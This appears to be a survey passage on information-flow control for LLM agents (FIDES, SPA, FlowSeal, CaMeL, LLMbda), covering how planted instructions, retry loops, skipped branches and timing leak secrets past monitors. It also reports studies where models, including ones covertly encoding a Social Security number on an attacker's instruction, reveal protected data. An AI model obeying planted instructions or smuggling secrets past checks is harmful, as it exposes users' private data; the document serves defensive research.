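With checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic planner, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. The paper's estimate of the loss from the extra machinery is 6.3 points, which is the gap between the two planners with o1 and no checks. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES with checks completed fewer tasks, by about 23 points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o. Some of this loss is intended, since several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. GPT-4o also confused variable names and called tools it didn't need. Both models are old, and the difference between them suggests that newer models would lose less to such mistakes.

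The tests show little about what a passive observer could learn, because FIDES hid only untrusted data, not confidential data, and ran without the software that enforces answer types. For tools that send messages, the policy even let confidential data go to unauthorised readers if the context was trusted. Costa and colleagues compare this with robust declassification, because only trusted data can lead to such a disclosure. The policy wouldn't prevent an assistant from telling the colleague about the gastroscopy by mistake.

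### SPA, which also tracks implicit flows

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system for agents that keep results between requests. For each request, a model writes one complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can retrieve stored results, call tools, query an isolated model, display text, branch and loop. A checker then goes through the plan using only labels. If the plan passes, ordinary code executes it.

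To track implicit flows, the checker keeps a label pc for the circumstances under which a step runs. When a plan branches on a condition with label λ, the checker examines both branches under the combined label

pc′ = pc ⊔ λ.

The checker allows a tool call only if pc′ combined with the labels of all the inputs satisfies the tool's policy. In the taxi example, the plan branches on whether the client will have sedation, so everything inside the branches is for the client only, and the checker rejects the whole plan. It does this before anyone has looked up the reason for the appointment, so a physiotherapy patient would get the same rejection, and the refusal reveals nothing.

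Failures can still leak information, because SPA abandons a request if a step fails. Suppose the isolated model can't fit its answer into the required format when the reason is a gastroscopy, and a later step in the plan sends the colleague a harmless message. The colleague would then receive the message only if the reason was something else, and the message's label wouldn't show this.

Stored results keep their labels. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent reads an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The planner sees only a description of the stored invoice. When the plan retrieves the account number, the number is still labeled untrusted, so the checker rejects the payment.

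Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano. With flow control off, planning in advance stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks. Flow control stopped those four as well, but it reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% in a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests. The lost tasks usually failed integrity checks, because many ordinary tasks pass untrusted data to tools that require trusted input. The figures therefore don't measure how much tracking implicit flows of secrets reduces task completion. Girrens and Wang also consider the attack a weak test of stored data, since few of the planted instructions could take effect in a later request.

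### A language model as the judge of a release

Labels track where data has been, so they can block a harmless sentence that a model wrote after reading a secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide such cases. Its system, FlowSeal, intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation, and outputs SAFE or BLOCKED.

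FlowSeal is designed to protect against outsiders who manipulate an agent through ordinary requests. In one attack, the outsider creates a shared page of true and false claims about a patient and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves reveal the diagnosis, which makes this an implicit flow. When the agent's only protection was an elaborate prompt about checking consent, it disclosed 75.6% of the sensitive items under this attack, compared with 2.3% with FlowSeal. For another attack, which presented the disclosure as joint work on a document, the figure fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best prompt-based defence.

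Shim and colleagues prove that text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the judge wrongly answers SAFE, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens. When they replaced the judge with one that always answered SAFE, leakage in the joint-work attack rose to 24.9%. With one that always answered BLOCKED, leakage was 1.3%, but the agents completed no harmless tasks. The real judge sometimes missed paraphrases, and in one case the agent revealed a health detail that nobody had registered as protected.

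Agents with FlowSeal also shared less when disclosure was proper. In a test where the patient would have agreed to share the records, they shared them 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with prompt-based defences, mainly because the FlowSeal agents asked for consent less often.

FIDES checks its policies in ordinary code, so Shim and colleagues are wrong to criticise it for leaving policy enforcement to the language model. FlowSeal relies much more on a model's judgement. Its judge compares a text with the secret, whereas noninterference requires comparing the text with what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. A taxi booking with only an address and a time could easily look safe to such a judge. Shim and colleagues also expect that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that would each pass the judge's check.

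Like a monitor's refusal, the judge's verdict can also reveal the secret. A stranger could ask the assistant to post the three possible reasons on a shared page, one at a time. If the judge blocks only the one that matches the medical notes, the stranger can tell from the missing entry which reason is true.

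## LLMbda and the leaks it found in CaMeL

FIDES chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones. In CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, a trusted model writes the whole plan as a program before seeing any data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in restricted Python that fetches the email, asks a second model, which has no tools, to extract the address, and sends the reminder to that address.

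A special interpreter runs the program and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". The policy is needed because text planted in the email could trick the second model into returning an attacker's address, and the dual-model design alone would send the reminder there. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the email, so the policy can refuse it or ask the user.

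Planted text can't add a step to the program, because the planning model has already finished writing it. But as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, planted text can still influence which of the program's branches runs. A fixed plan also has a practical drawback, because if a tool's result shows that the task needs another step, the agent can take that step only if the program allowed for it.

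### A skipped branch and a retry loop

CaMeL tracks some implicit flows that FIDES lets through. If the program books a taxi only when the client will have sedation, the condition makes the booking secret, and the policy can block it. But Garby and colleagues show that the information can get out if the program stores its decision in a variable first. A shortened version of their example, adapted to the appointment assistant, is:

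```
book = True
if not sedation: book = False
if book: book_taxi()
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when an assignment to it runs under a secret condition. For a physiotherapy patient, the assignment in the second line runs, so `book` becomes false and secret, and no taxi comes. For a gastroscopy patient, the assignment doesn't run, so `book` stays true and public, and the policy allows the booking. The taxi firm receives a booking if and only if the patient will have sedation. Garby and colleagues' full version adds a second variable, which leaves the final one public whatever the secret is.

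An interpreter that tracks only the lines that run can't mark a variable based on an assignment that was skipped. Fenton described this problem in 1974. A planted instruction can't add code with this problem to a CaMeL program, but the planning model could write it by accident, since programmers often set a default and override it later.

The other leak is outside the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planning model for a new one, in an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most definitions of security allow one such bit per run, but the loop allows many runs. Seven attempts that each depend on a different binary digit of the door code would reveal the whole code. Each attempt starts with public labels, even though it runs only because the previous one failed. CaMeL censors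 the error messages it returns to the planning model, but nobody has proved a limit on how much information still gets through.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to systems of several agents. Their version still has the leak through skipped branches, but it avoids the other leak because it doesn't retry failed programs. They also found that labels get lost when one agent instructs another. In their example, three agents all run CaMeL. The first reads job applications from a database, and the second puts a summary into an instruction that tells the third to send it to Julie. The third agent treats its instructions as trusted, so a sentence planted in the database made it email the applicants' data to an outsider as well.

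In tests with five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded when the agents had to pass data separately from instructions. Li and colleagues note that labels also get lost when data passes through a tool that doesn't track them.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues' answer is to write the whole agent, including its retry loop, in one small language that tracks labels at every step. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions, with four operations on a conversation with a model:

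- `send e` adds the value of e to the conversation.
- `recv` samples the model's response, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code.
- `fork e` runs e and then restores the conversation to what it was before.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

As in FIDES, every value has a label that passes to whatever is computed from it. In the simplest version, the label is a set that can contain U for untrusted and S for secret. The conversation also has a label, which covers everything the program has sent. Like SPA, the interpreter tracks the labels of the values that influenced the choice of the current step.

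A response gets the label of the conversation that produced it, again as in FIDES, and so does everything the response's code computes.

A program also may not send anything to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program sends the model a message saying that x is false. If a secret is true, the program sends a second message saying that x is true. It then asks the model for x. The interpreter stops the program at the second message. If it marked the conversation as secret instead, it would have the same flaw as CaMeL, because the conversation would stay public whenever the secret was false.

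The dual-model design is a short program in this language. To read a delivery notice, the assistant forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the notice and receives an answer. The answer is labelled untrusted, but the main conversation never contains the notice. A tool can check labels itself, so the mail tool can block secret text from being sent to a stranger.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also puts the retry logic in the same language as the agent's code. It uses Haskell, whose type checker rejects policy-breaking code before it runs.

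### Noninterference when a run may stop

The main theorem compares two starting points, each consisting of a conversation C and a program e. Write

(C₀, e₀) ∼ₘ (C₁, e₁)

if they differ only in parts that the observer m may not see. For the colleague, two contexts with different medical reasons are related in this way.

Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the two runs end in an outcome that looks like q to the observer. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs stop with an error or never finish. Ordinary probabilistic noninterference would require μ₀ = μ₁. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference requires only that there be a single function ω with

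μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Letting some of the unfinished runs finish could make the two sets of probabilities equal. Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program that doesn't relabel data meets this condition for every observer.

Suppose the assistant writes "Hello" or "Hi" with probability 0.5 each before a gastroscopy. Before physiotherapy, it writes "Hello" with probability 0.5 and otherwise stops. The condition holds because ω can be the gastroscopy probabilities. The even-or-odd program fails the condition because ω would have to give both outputs a probability of at least 0.99.

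Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish. That would wrongly reject the greeting example, because every finished run before physiotherapy outputs "Hello", but only half of those before a gastroscopy do.

If every run finishes, the condition is the same as ordinary probabilistic noninterference. Otherwise, the distance between the two sets of outcomes is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 2% of runs fail to finish whatever the medical reason, a colleague guessing between two equally likely reasons will be right at most 51% of the time.

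The proof constructs ω using a modified run of the program. When a computation's label becomes invisible to the observer, the modified run skips that computation and continues with an empty value. It can't get stuck in a computation it skips, so each visible outcome is at least as likely as in the real run. It also never uses the secret, so the outcomes have the same probabilities from both starting points, and these probabilities are ω. Smith and Alpízar's earlier proof for a simpler language deleted the secret computations from the program's text before the run, which isn't possible when a model writes some of the code during the run.

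### Endorsing data from an attacker

Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, such as the delivery time in a courier's notice. LLMbda's `endorse` operation marks an untrusted value as trusted. An attacker can then influence values that count as trusted, so the original theorem can't hold for trust labels.

The insulated version of the theorem shows that endorsing doesn't weaken secrecy. Noninterference still holds for an observer who ignores trust labels and sees everything that isn't secret, whatever text the attacker plants and whatever the program endorses. In the earlier example, where a delivery notice makes the choice of slot depend on the door code, the choice would be labelled secret, and endorsing it wouldn't remove that label. Endorsing also has no effect inside code that comes from untrusted text, because everything such code computes stays untrusted.

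The theorem also holds if the two kinds of label swap roles. The operation is then declassification, which marks secret data as public, and the theorem protects trust instead of secrecy.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Garby and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, which is also the language of the program that runs the agent and calls the model. They also proved that if each model response is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation so far, this program produces outcomes with exactly the probabilities used in the noninterference theorem.

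The code that contacts the model over the network is outside the proofs. As with FIDES, the guarantee also depends on correct labels.

### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested the language by writing an agent called Randori and running it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In LLMbda, if a plan fails after reading an untrusted file, the next plan is untrusted too. CaMeL's retry loop ignores this problem. Randori therefore tests its plans on invented data, where reading a file always returns the same placeholder text. The model writes a final version only after a plan works on the invented data, and that version runs once on the real account.

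The agent faced nine attacks on each of 16 tasks, and it ran every combination three times with each of three models. The attack succeeded in two of these 1,296 runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. A dash marks a combination that Garby and colleagues didn't report.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
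| Randori, without endorsing | – | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7 | – | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5 | – | 37.5 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL did with them on. However, the margins of error are about 19 to 27 percentage points, and some of Randori's advantage comes from allowing more, since it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, in a less strict form. CaMeL stopped every attack in the 588 runs that finished with its policies on, and let through 5 attacks in 622 runs with them off.

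Planning in advance is also a large part of why the attack rates are low. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that a sensible plan for the user's task would never use.

Both successful attacks on Randori were on the same task, with GPT-5.2. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed what it read and paid the attacker. This is consistent with the theorem, which protects secrets from endorsed data but doesn't prevent endorsed data from directing a payment. If the plan hadn't endorsed the data, the interpreter would have blocked the attack, but also the honest version of the task. Labels can't distinguish the two cases, because both payment requests come from the same file.

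Like the FIDES tests, these show little about what a passive observer could learn.

### Writing to a stranger

The theorem holds however the model behaves, even if an attacker controls the model. The interpreter labels each response by what the model has read, regardless of the response's content. This makes the guarantee strong but seriously limits an assistant that writes to strangers.

Suppose the medical notes are in the conversation and the model writes to the colleague, "Would Wednesday suit you?" This reply is labelled secret even if the model would have written the same words for every patient. The mail tool can refuse to send it, or the program can declassify it first. But declassifying the reply releases it, and the theorem doesn't limit what a released message reveals, even if the message is "It's a gastroscopy."

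The problem doesn't arise if the model never reads the secret. For example, ordinary code can insert the door code into an email to the nurse or check whether a slot is free. But the problem remains when the model has to know the secret to choose its words, such as when it explains tactfully why breakfast is impossible.

A designer could restrict releases to a short list of messages, much as FIDES restricts some answers. Garby and colleagues describe such a restriction for endorsing, but they haven't proved a bound on how much influence the attacker would still have.

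They are also sceptical about adapting conditions such as gradual release to systems that involve chance. Suppose a program releases an encrypted value and later publishes the random key. The observer learns nothing from the release itself but can decrypt the value once the key is published. The observer's knowledge therefore grows at a different event from the one the programmer marked as a release.

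LLMbda makes releases easier to inspect because a program has to declare each one. An agent that mostly works with its owner's files may have only a few to check. But an assistant that answers strangers may have to release nearly everything it writes. Most of its output then has no guarantee against leaks, and its operator can only test whether the wording gives secrets away.

### Time and unfinished runs

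The theorem covers only a run's final conversation and value, not how long the run takes. Suppose the assistant forks the conversation, asks the model to summarise the medical notes, discards the summary and sends the colleague a fixed reply. The reply's text doesn't depend on the notes, and the theorem holds. But if the notes on a gastroscopy are longer and take longer to summarise, the colleague can learn something from the delay.

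Unfinished runs are a more direct problem, because the theorem allows a secret to determine whether a run finishes. Moving the retry loop into the language prevents the agent from repeating this leak unnoticed. But strangers can start new runs by writing to the agent again, and each run can reveal another bit, so the bound on distance helps only if runs rarely stop before finishing.

Tools that act immediately can leak even more in a single run. In the AgentDojo tests, the software applied the agent's changes only after a run had finished, but a real mail tool sends each message at once. A program could email the numbers from 00 upwards and stop when it reached the door code, so the last number to arrive would be the code. The theorem would still hold, because a run that stops has no final outcome in the model.

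### Actions that are safe only one at a time

Many agent systems check each tool call separately and treat a series of approved calls as approved. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (October 2026), Pandey, Jain and colleagues showed that individually approved calls can be unsafe together.

In the simplest cases, disclosures that are each allowed add up to more than the agent should reveal. Pandey and colleagues set a limit on how much a calendar agent based on the small model Qwen3-30B could disclose in total. Every action passed its own check, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose still let through 20 violations in another 60 runs, while one that kept a running total let through none.

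Other violations can't be detected from one run, even with a complete record of it. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal whether slots are free or busy, but not why. If a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10. If it contains a confidential interview, the assistant offers slot 11, although the same slots are free in both cases. Either offer is acceptable alone, but the choice of slot reveals why the busy slot is taken.

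The condition requires any two runs with the same task and the same permitted information to disclose the same thing. Since a violation involves two runs, a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any run, however capable it is. If the agent samples its replies, even comparing many runs gives only statistical evidence, because two replies may differ by chance.

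Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge the scheduling example one action at a time. Eight never blocked it in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked it in three. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and the other detected it in 17 of 30 trials. The example was constructed, and real agents may not behave this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 scheduling runs, so its leak rate on that task is below about 4%.

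LLMbda also monitors one run at a time. It can still rule out these leaks, except those through unfinished runs, but only by blocking some harmless messages, such as the question about Wednesday, along with the harmful replies. Any monitor of single runs must either miss some leaks or block some harmless messages, so the limitation on writing to strangers is not specific to LLMbda.

Pandey and colleagues point out that an operator can avoid this choice by writing each message from only the permitted information. But a model that isn't given the reason a slot is busy could offer a meeting an hour after the sedation.

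## Models that refused to state a number and still revealed it

If labels can't protect an assistant's wording, its operator has to test the wording. A common test is to give the model a secret, collect its replies and ask a second model whether any of them states or implies the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues looked for secrets in replies that would pass such a test. They gave eight models a number to protect, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers could still recover short numbers from most of them by asking for something else, such as a list of random numbers.

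### The predicate inference game

A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a context, such as "Is the first digit of the door code a 4?" Write φ(c) for the answer in context c, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The game has three steps:

1. A challenger draws a model and a context c at random.
2. The attacker sends k prompts, one at a time, and receives a sampled response to each.
3. The attacker guesses the answer and wins if the guess equals φ(c).

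The attacker practises before the game starts. It writes its own confidentiality instruction, inserts secrets of its own choosing and queries the public model, so it knows the right answer in every practice context. From the responses it estimates P(r | p, b), the probability of response r to prompt p when the answer is b. During the game it computes

L_b = P(r₁ | p₁, b) · … · P(r_k | p_k, b)

for b = 0 and b = 1, and guesses the value with the larger product.

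Fairoze and colleagues call this attacker optimal, which is right for a single response when both answers are equally likely beforehand. With several responses, the product assumes that they are independent once the answer is fixed. But they all come from one context, and the other digits in it also affect them, so an attacker that accounted for this could do better.

The attacker has to know the model, roughly what kind of context it has, and how many digits the secret has. It doesn't need the operator's exact instructions or any token probabilities. The attack works only if the operator has named a particular value as confidential, because the decoder can't recover anything from a general instruction to be discreet. The attacker sends its practice queries to the model's provider, so the victim never sees them. For two-digit secrets, a full set of these queries cost from $3.47 for GPT-5.4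 nano to $522.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the attacker can reuse the result against every user of that model.

### Lists of random numbers

The main experiment covered two models each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all current in April 2026. Each model was given a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number and told never to reveal, hint at or encode it. For each model and length, Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 secrets and sampled ten responses to each of 18 prompts. They trained small language models to predict the digits from the responses, and tested these decoders on a tenth of the secrets.

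| Digits | Best result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every secret, on six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 | Every secret, on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 | 82% of secrets, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01% |
| 8 | 41% of digits, on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

Some models leaked far less. On GPT-5.4 nano, the best decoder found only 37% of one-digit secrets. Fairoze and colleagues put nano and Grok 4.1 Fast in a resistant group, for which recovery never exceeded chance on secrets of four digits or more. But they also report that the best attack found the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30% of the time on every model except nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast evidently leaked some information.

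Each of these figures is the highest score over many combinations of prompt, decoder and number of responses. With 100 test secrets, a decoder that guesses at random gets about 10% of first digits right, but the best of a hundred such decoders would typically reach about 18% by luck, so Nano's best score of 19% on the first digit of an eight-digit secret is no evidence of a leak. Luck can't explain a score of 82% on four-digit secrets. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets also did no more than two percentage points better than chance.

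The perfect scores need careful interpretation because, at one and two digits, every value in the test data also occurred in the training data. A real attacker can also train on every value, since there are only a hundred two-digit codes. But when the researchers kept ten two-digit codes out of training in a later test, the decoder got 43% of digits right on Opus and 70% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Although both results are well above the 10% expected from guessing, they suggest that the perfect scores depended partly on having the same codes in the training data.

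The prompts that worked best asked for many numbers of the same length as the secret, such as 20 random two-digit numbers. Open-ended writing and short conversations revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. The paper calls all its prompts ordinary requests, but it would be odd for a stranger to ask an appointment assistant for a page of random numbers.

The 82% came from an attacker that adapted its prompts. It asked for random four-digit numbers, predicted the secret's first digit from the response, then asked for numbers starting with that digit, and so on. If the model avoids one number in ten thousand, a short list will hardly show it. Once the attacker has predicted the first three digits, only ten numbers are left, and a missing one is easy to spot. With fixed prompts, the best result on Opus was 44%. The adaptive attacker also had a larger decoder and 50,000 practice secrets,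 so adapting the prompts may not explain the whole improvement. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it did worse than fixed prompts, with 23% against 44%.

One-digit secrets left traces even in replies to requests the researchers hadn't written. They took 178 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and deleted every digit from the responses. A decoder that used a numerical summary of each response's meaning still identified Opus's secret digit 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4, response length worked best, identifying the digit 41% of the time. A model that avoids the digit 3 may also avoid certain dates, prices and numbered lists, which could explain why the rest of the text changes. However, the test had only 80 cases, and important secrets are usually longer than one digit.

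*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports a similar effect with a different method. The attacker sends harmless queries to the target and uses a weaker model as a stand-in. The paper reports success rates of up to 80% on models that process both images and text.

### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues think the leaks come from suppression. A model that must protect the code 47 avoids writing 47, even in a list of random numbers where it would be harmless. An observer who collects enough lists can see which number is missing. The researchers measure suppression for a secret of N digits as

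1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ,

where P(secret) is the share of the protected value among all the N-digit numbers the model writes. The result is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes the secret as often as chance would.

The most direct evidence comes from contexts that held several other numbers of the same length. Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote the protected number, and Opus wrote it between 2 and 11 times less often than the other numbers. The decoder still found the whole two-digit secret in 54% of cases on Gemini and 38% on Opus. Its guesses matched the other numbers no more often than chance, so it hadn't learned to pick up just any number in the context. The other numbers may also leave traces, because the researchers had trained the decoder to find the protected one.

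Some models hid the secret better when it was surrounded by other information. When it was one entry in a memory file and the context also contained a biography full of other numbers, recovery fell to 3% on Opus and to 1%, the chance rate, on GPT-5.4, but stayed at 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In another test, the researchers changed the confidentiality instruction but kept the decoders they had trained on the standard instruction. The table shows the percentage of digits the decoders got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%.

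| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal policy | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| Standard instruction | 43 | 42 | 70 |
| One short line | 5 | 17 | 69 |
| Entry in a memory file | 4 | 8 | 66 |

On Opus and GPT-5.4, the sternest instruction, the formal policy, made the secret easiest to recover. A mismatch between training and test can't explain this, because the decoders did better on the formal policy than on the instruction they were trained on. But it might explain the low figures. In the experiment with other numbers in the context, decoders recovered 23% of whole codes on Opus and 32% on GPT-5.4 when the secret was in a memory file and there was little other text, so a casual instruction is not a reliable defence. The test also used only ten codes and a single run, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, an operator who responds to these leaks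 with a sterner instruction may well make them worse.

The comparison across models is weaker than it looks. The researchers measure leakage by how uncertain the decoder remains about the secret, which for a two-digit secret is 6.64 bits if it has learned nothing. Models that suppress more leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight, but nearly all of this comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leaky models, the correlation is 0.5. With three models it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so 0.5 is almost no evidence of a relationship. Opus suppresses slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaks more. The eight models also come from only four companies, and those from the same company probably share much of their training.

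OLMo-3-32B-Think is an open model with published versions from four stages of training. The decoder's uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits for the base model, which only continues text, to 1.37 bits for the final model. Training on example answers accounted for 0.98 bits of the drop, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers for another 0.52. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that post-training increases leakage. But the base model's 2.91 bits is already far below the 6.64 bits expected with no information about the secret, so about 70% of the final leakage was there before any of this training. A base model might simply repeat a code it has just read rather than suppress it.

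The best decoder found the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit secrets every time. Gemini can't have revealed that digit only by avoiding the exact secret, because one missing number among a hundred million would not be noticeable. It must also have avoided or favoured some larger group, perhaps all numbers beginning with the same digit as the secret.

### Stories written around a secret word

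Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found that a model can withhold a secret word from a story and still reveal it. They gave a model a secret word and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained their secret words. A second model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word. When the first model was told only to keep the word private, the second picked correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One story for the word "violin" featured an old stringed instrument.

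When the instruction told the model to avoid every association with the word, the guesser usually did worse than chance. On GPT-5.4 it was right only 9% of the time, so an observer who knows this can reverse each guess and be right 91% of the time. Under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but it set the story whose secret word was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

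With secret words, unlike digits, an ordinary secrecy instruction reduced leakage for most models. Without one, the guesser was right at least 97% of the time on four of the five models that Holtzman and West compared. On Opus, the instruction made no difference. Words probably differ from digits here because a model told only "your word is violin" takes this as a suggestion and writes about violins, whereas a model with a code in its context has no reason to put that code in a random list. An instruction can push the model away from the secret, but it is much harder for the model to stop at exactly the point where its text no longer depends on the secret.

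*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models became more likely to write a word after being told not to mention it, especially when distracting text on a related subject followed the instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a concept a model had to suppress remained readable in its internal states, although less clearly than one it was free to mention. A secret can therefore still make the model more or less likely to choose a particular next word.

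Holtzman and West also offer better evidence than the digit study that more capable models leak more, because they compared models of different sizes from the same family. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing measurable, while the guesser was right 84% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter model. No model leaked anything through short jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the joke couldn't reveal which of those 11 words Opus held.

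### Facts in a user's memory

Fairoze and colleagues also tested facts about a person. They placed a random selection from 15 memories in an invented user's profile into Claude Opus 4.6's context and had it carry out routine tasks, such as writing an email to a review committee. The attacker had to decide from the resulting text whether a given memory had been in the context. For comparison, a judge without the attacker's training read the same text and looked for memories that it repeated.

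The score is the share of present memories that the attacker detects minus the share of absent ones it wrongly reports. The trained attacker scored 0.319 and the judge 0.058. If a memory is equally likely to be present or absent, the trained attacker is right about 66% of the time and the judge about 53%. One email mentioned that the user had taken four days of leave, and both detected this. Only the trained attacker detected that the user had read two books on adoption, which the email didn't mention.

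The trained attacker detected more memories than the judge partly because it was less cautious. It detected 64% of the memories but also reported 32% of those that were absent, while the judge gave false alarms only 2.4% of the time. At the judge's false-alarm rate, the trained attacker would detect 14.0% of the memories, compared with the judge's 8.2%. This is still an improvement, but it comes from one user profile and one model, and an attacker trained on one person's memories might do worse with a stranger's.

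### A Social Security number in an agent's files

The third experiment used an active attacker. The researchers set up a personal assistant like those people run today and put a random nine-digit Social Security number in its file about the user, followed by up to 256,000 tokens of other notes. The attacker's first message told the assistant to express the first digit through a harmless-looking feature of its reply, and a follow-up message covered the other eight. A language model trained by reinforcement learning had come up with the wording of the first message.

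| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First digit recovered | 68 of 70 | 62 of 70 |
| Other eight digits, where the first had succeeded | 52 of 68 | 29 of 62 |
| Number also written out in plain digits | 69 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

The attacker got the whole number this way in 74% of trials with Claude and 41% with Gemini. As a control, the researchers asked each assistant for the number directly about 350 times, and neither revealed any of it.

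Only the Gemini result shows that an attacker can get a number past a check on wording. Claude wrote the number out while figuring out how to encode it, so a plain text search would have caught nearly every attack. The experiment also doesn't test suppression, because the attacker designed the code and the assistant followed it. Information-flow control such as FIDES's could have blocked the replies without examining them, because the sender wasn't allowed to read the file.

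None of the three experiments tested defences such as adding random variation to the output. The secret numbers were also uniformly random, whereas people often choose dates or simple patterns, which an attacker could take into account.

### What an ordinary recipient can work out

The colleague in the breakfast example had no trained decoder and worked out the medical reason from general knowledge. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues tested how often newer models' replies allow this kind of inference. They combined ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes such as diabetes, pregnancy and financial distress, and ten routine requests, such as confirming a hotel booking. They counted leaks only where the reply didn't need the sensitive information. They also ran every case without the sensitive memories and subtracted the guesses that were still right.

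The models were told to share only the personal details the recipient needed. The table shows how often a reply named the attribute and how often another model included it in its first three guesses.

| Model | Named (%) | Guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

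In one case without the privacy instruction, a woman with type 1 diabetes had to confirm her travel dates for a conference. In its reply, the assistant asked the hotel for a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin. Although the reply never mentioned diabetes, the guesser identified it immediately.

This example also shows that the gap between the two columns comes partly from how Huang and colleagues defined naming. They searched for a short list of words, which for diabetes included "diabetic" but not "insulin", though any attentive reader would say that the reply disclosed the illness. The guessing rates are for the worst of five sampled replies, while a real recipient usually gets one. Still, they are high for models given an explicit privacy instruction, and more reasoning before the reply didn't reliably lower them for GPT-6.1-Sol. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room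 has a refrigerator without saying why. A safer option is to withhold the medical records from the model when the task doesn't require them.

An outsider can learn more by choosing what to ask. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store a condensed description of their user in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*. Their attacker sends only ordinary requests and looks at what the agent chooses when the request doesn't specify. If the attacker asks for a restaurant and the agent suggests vegetarian ones, the user may be vegetarian, or the agent may favor those restaurants regardless of the user. To tell which, the attacker repeats the request, then asks the agent to arrange catering. It accepts a claim about the user only if later choices support the claim and none contradicts it.

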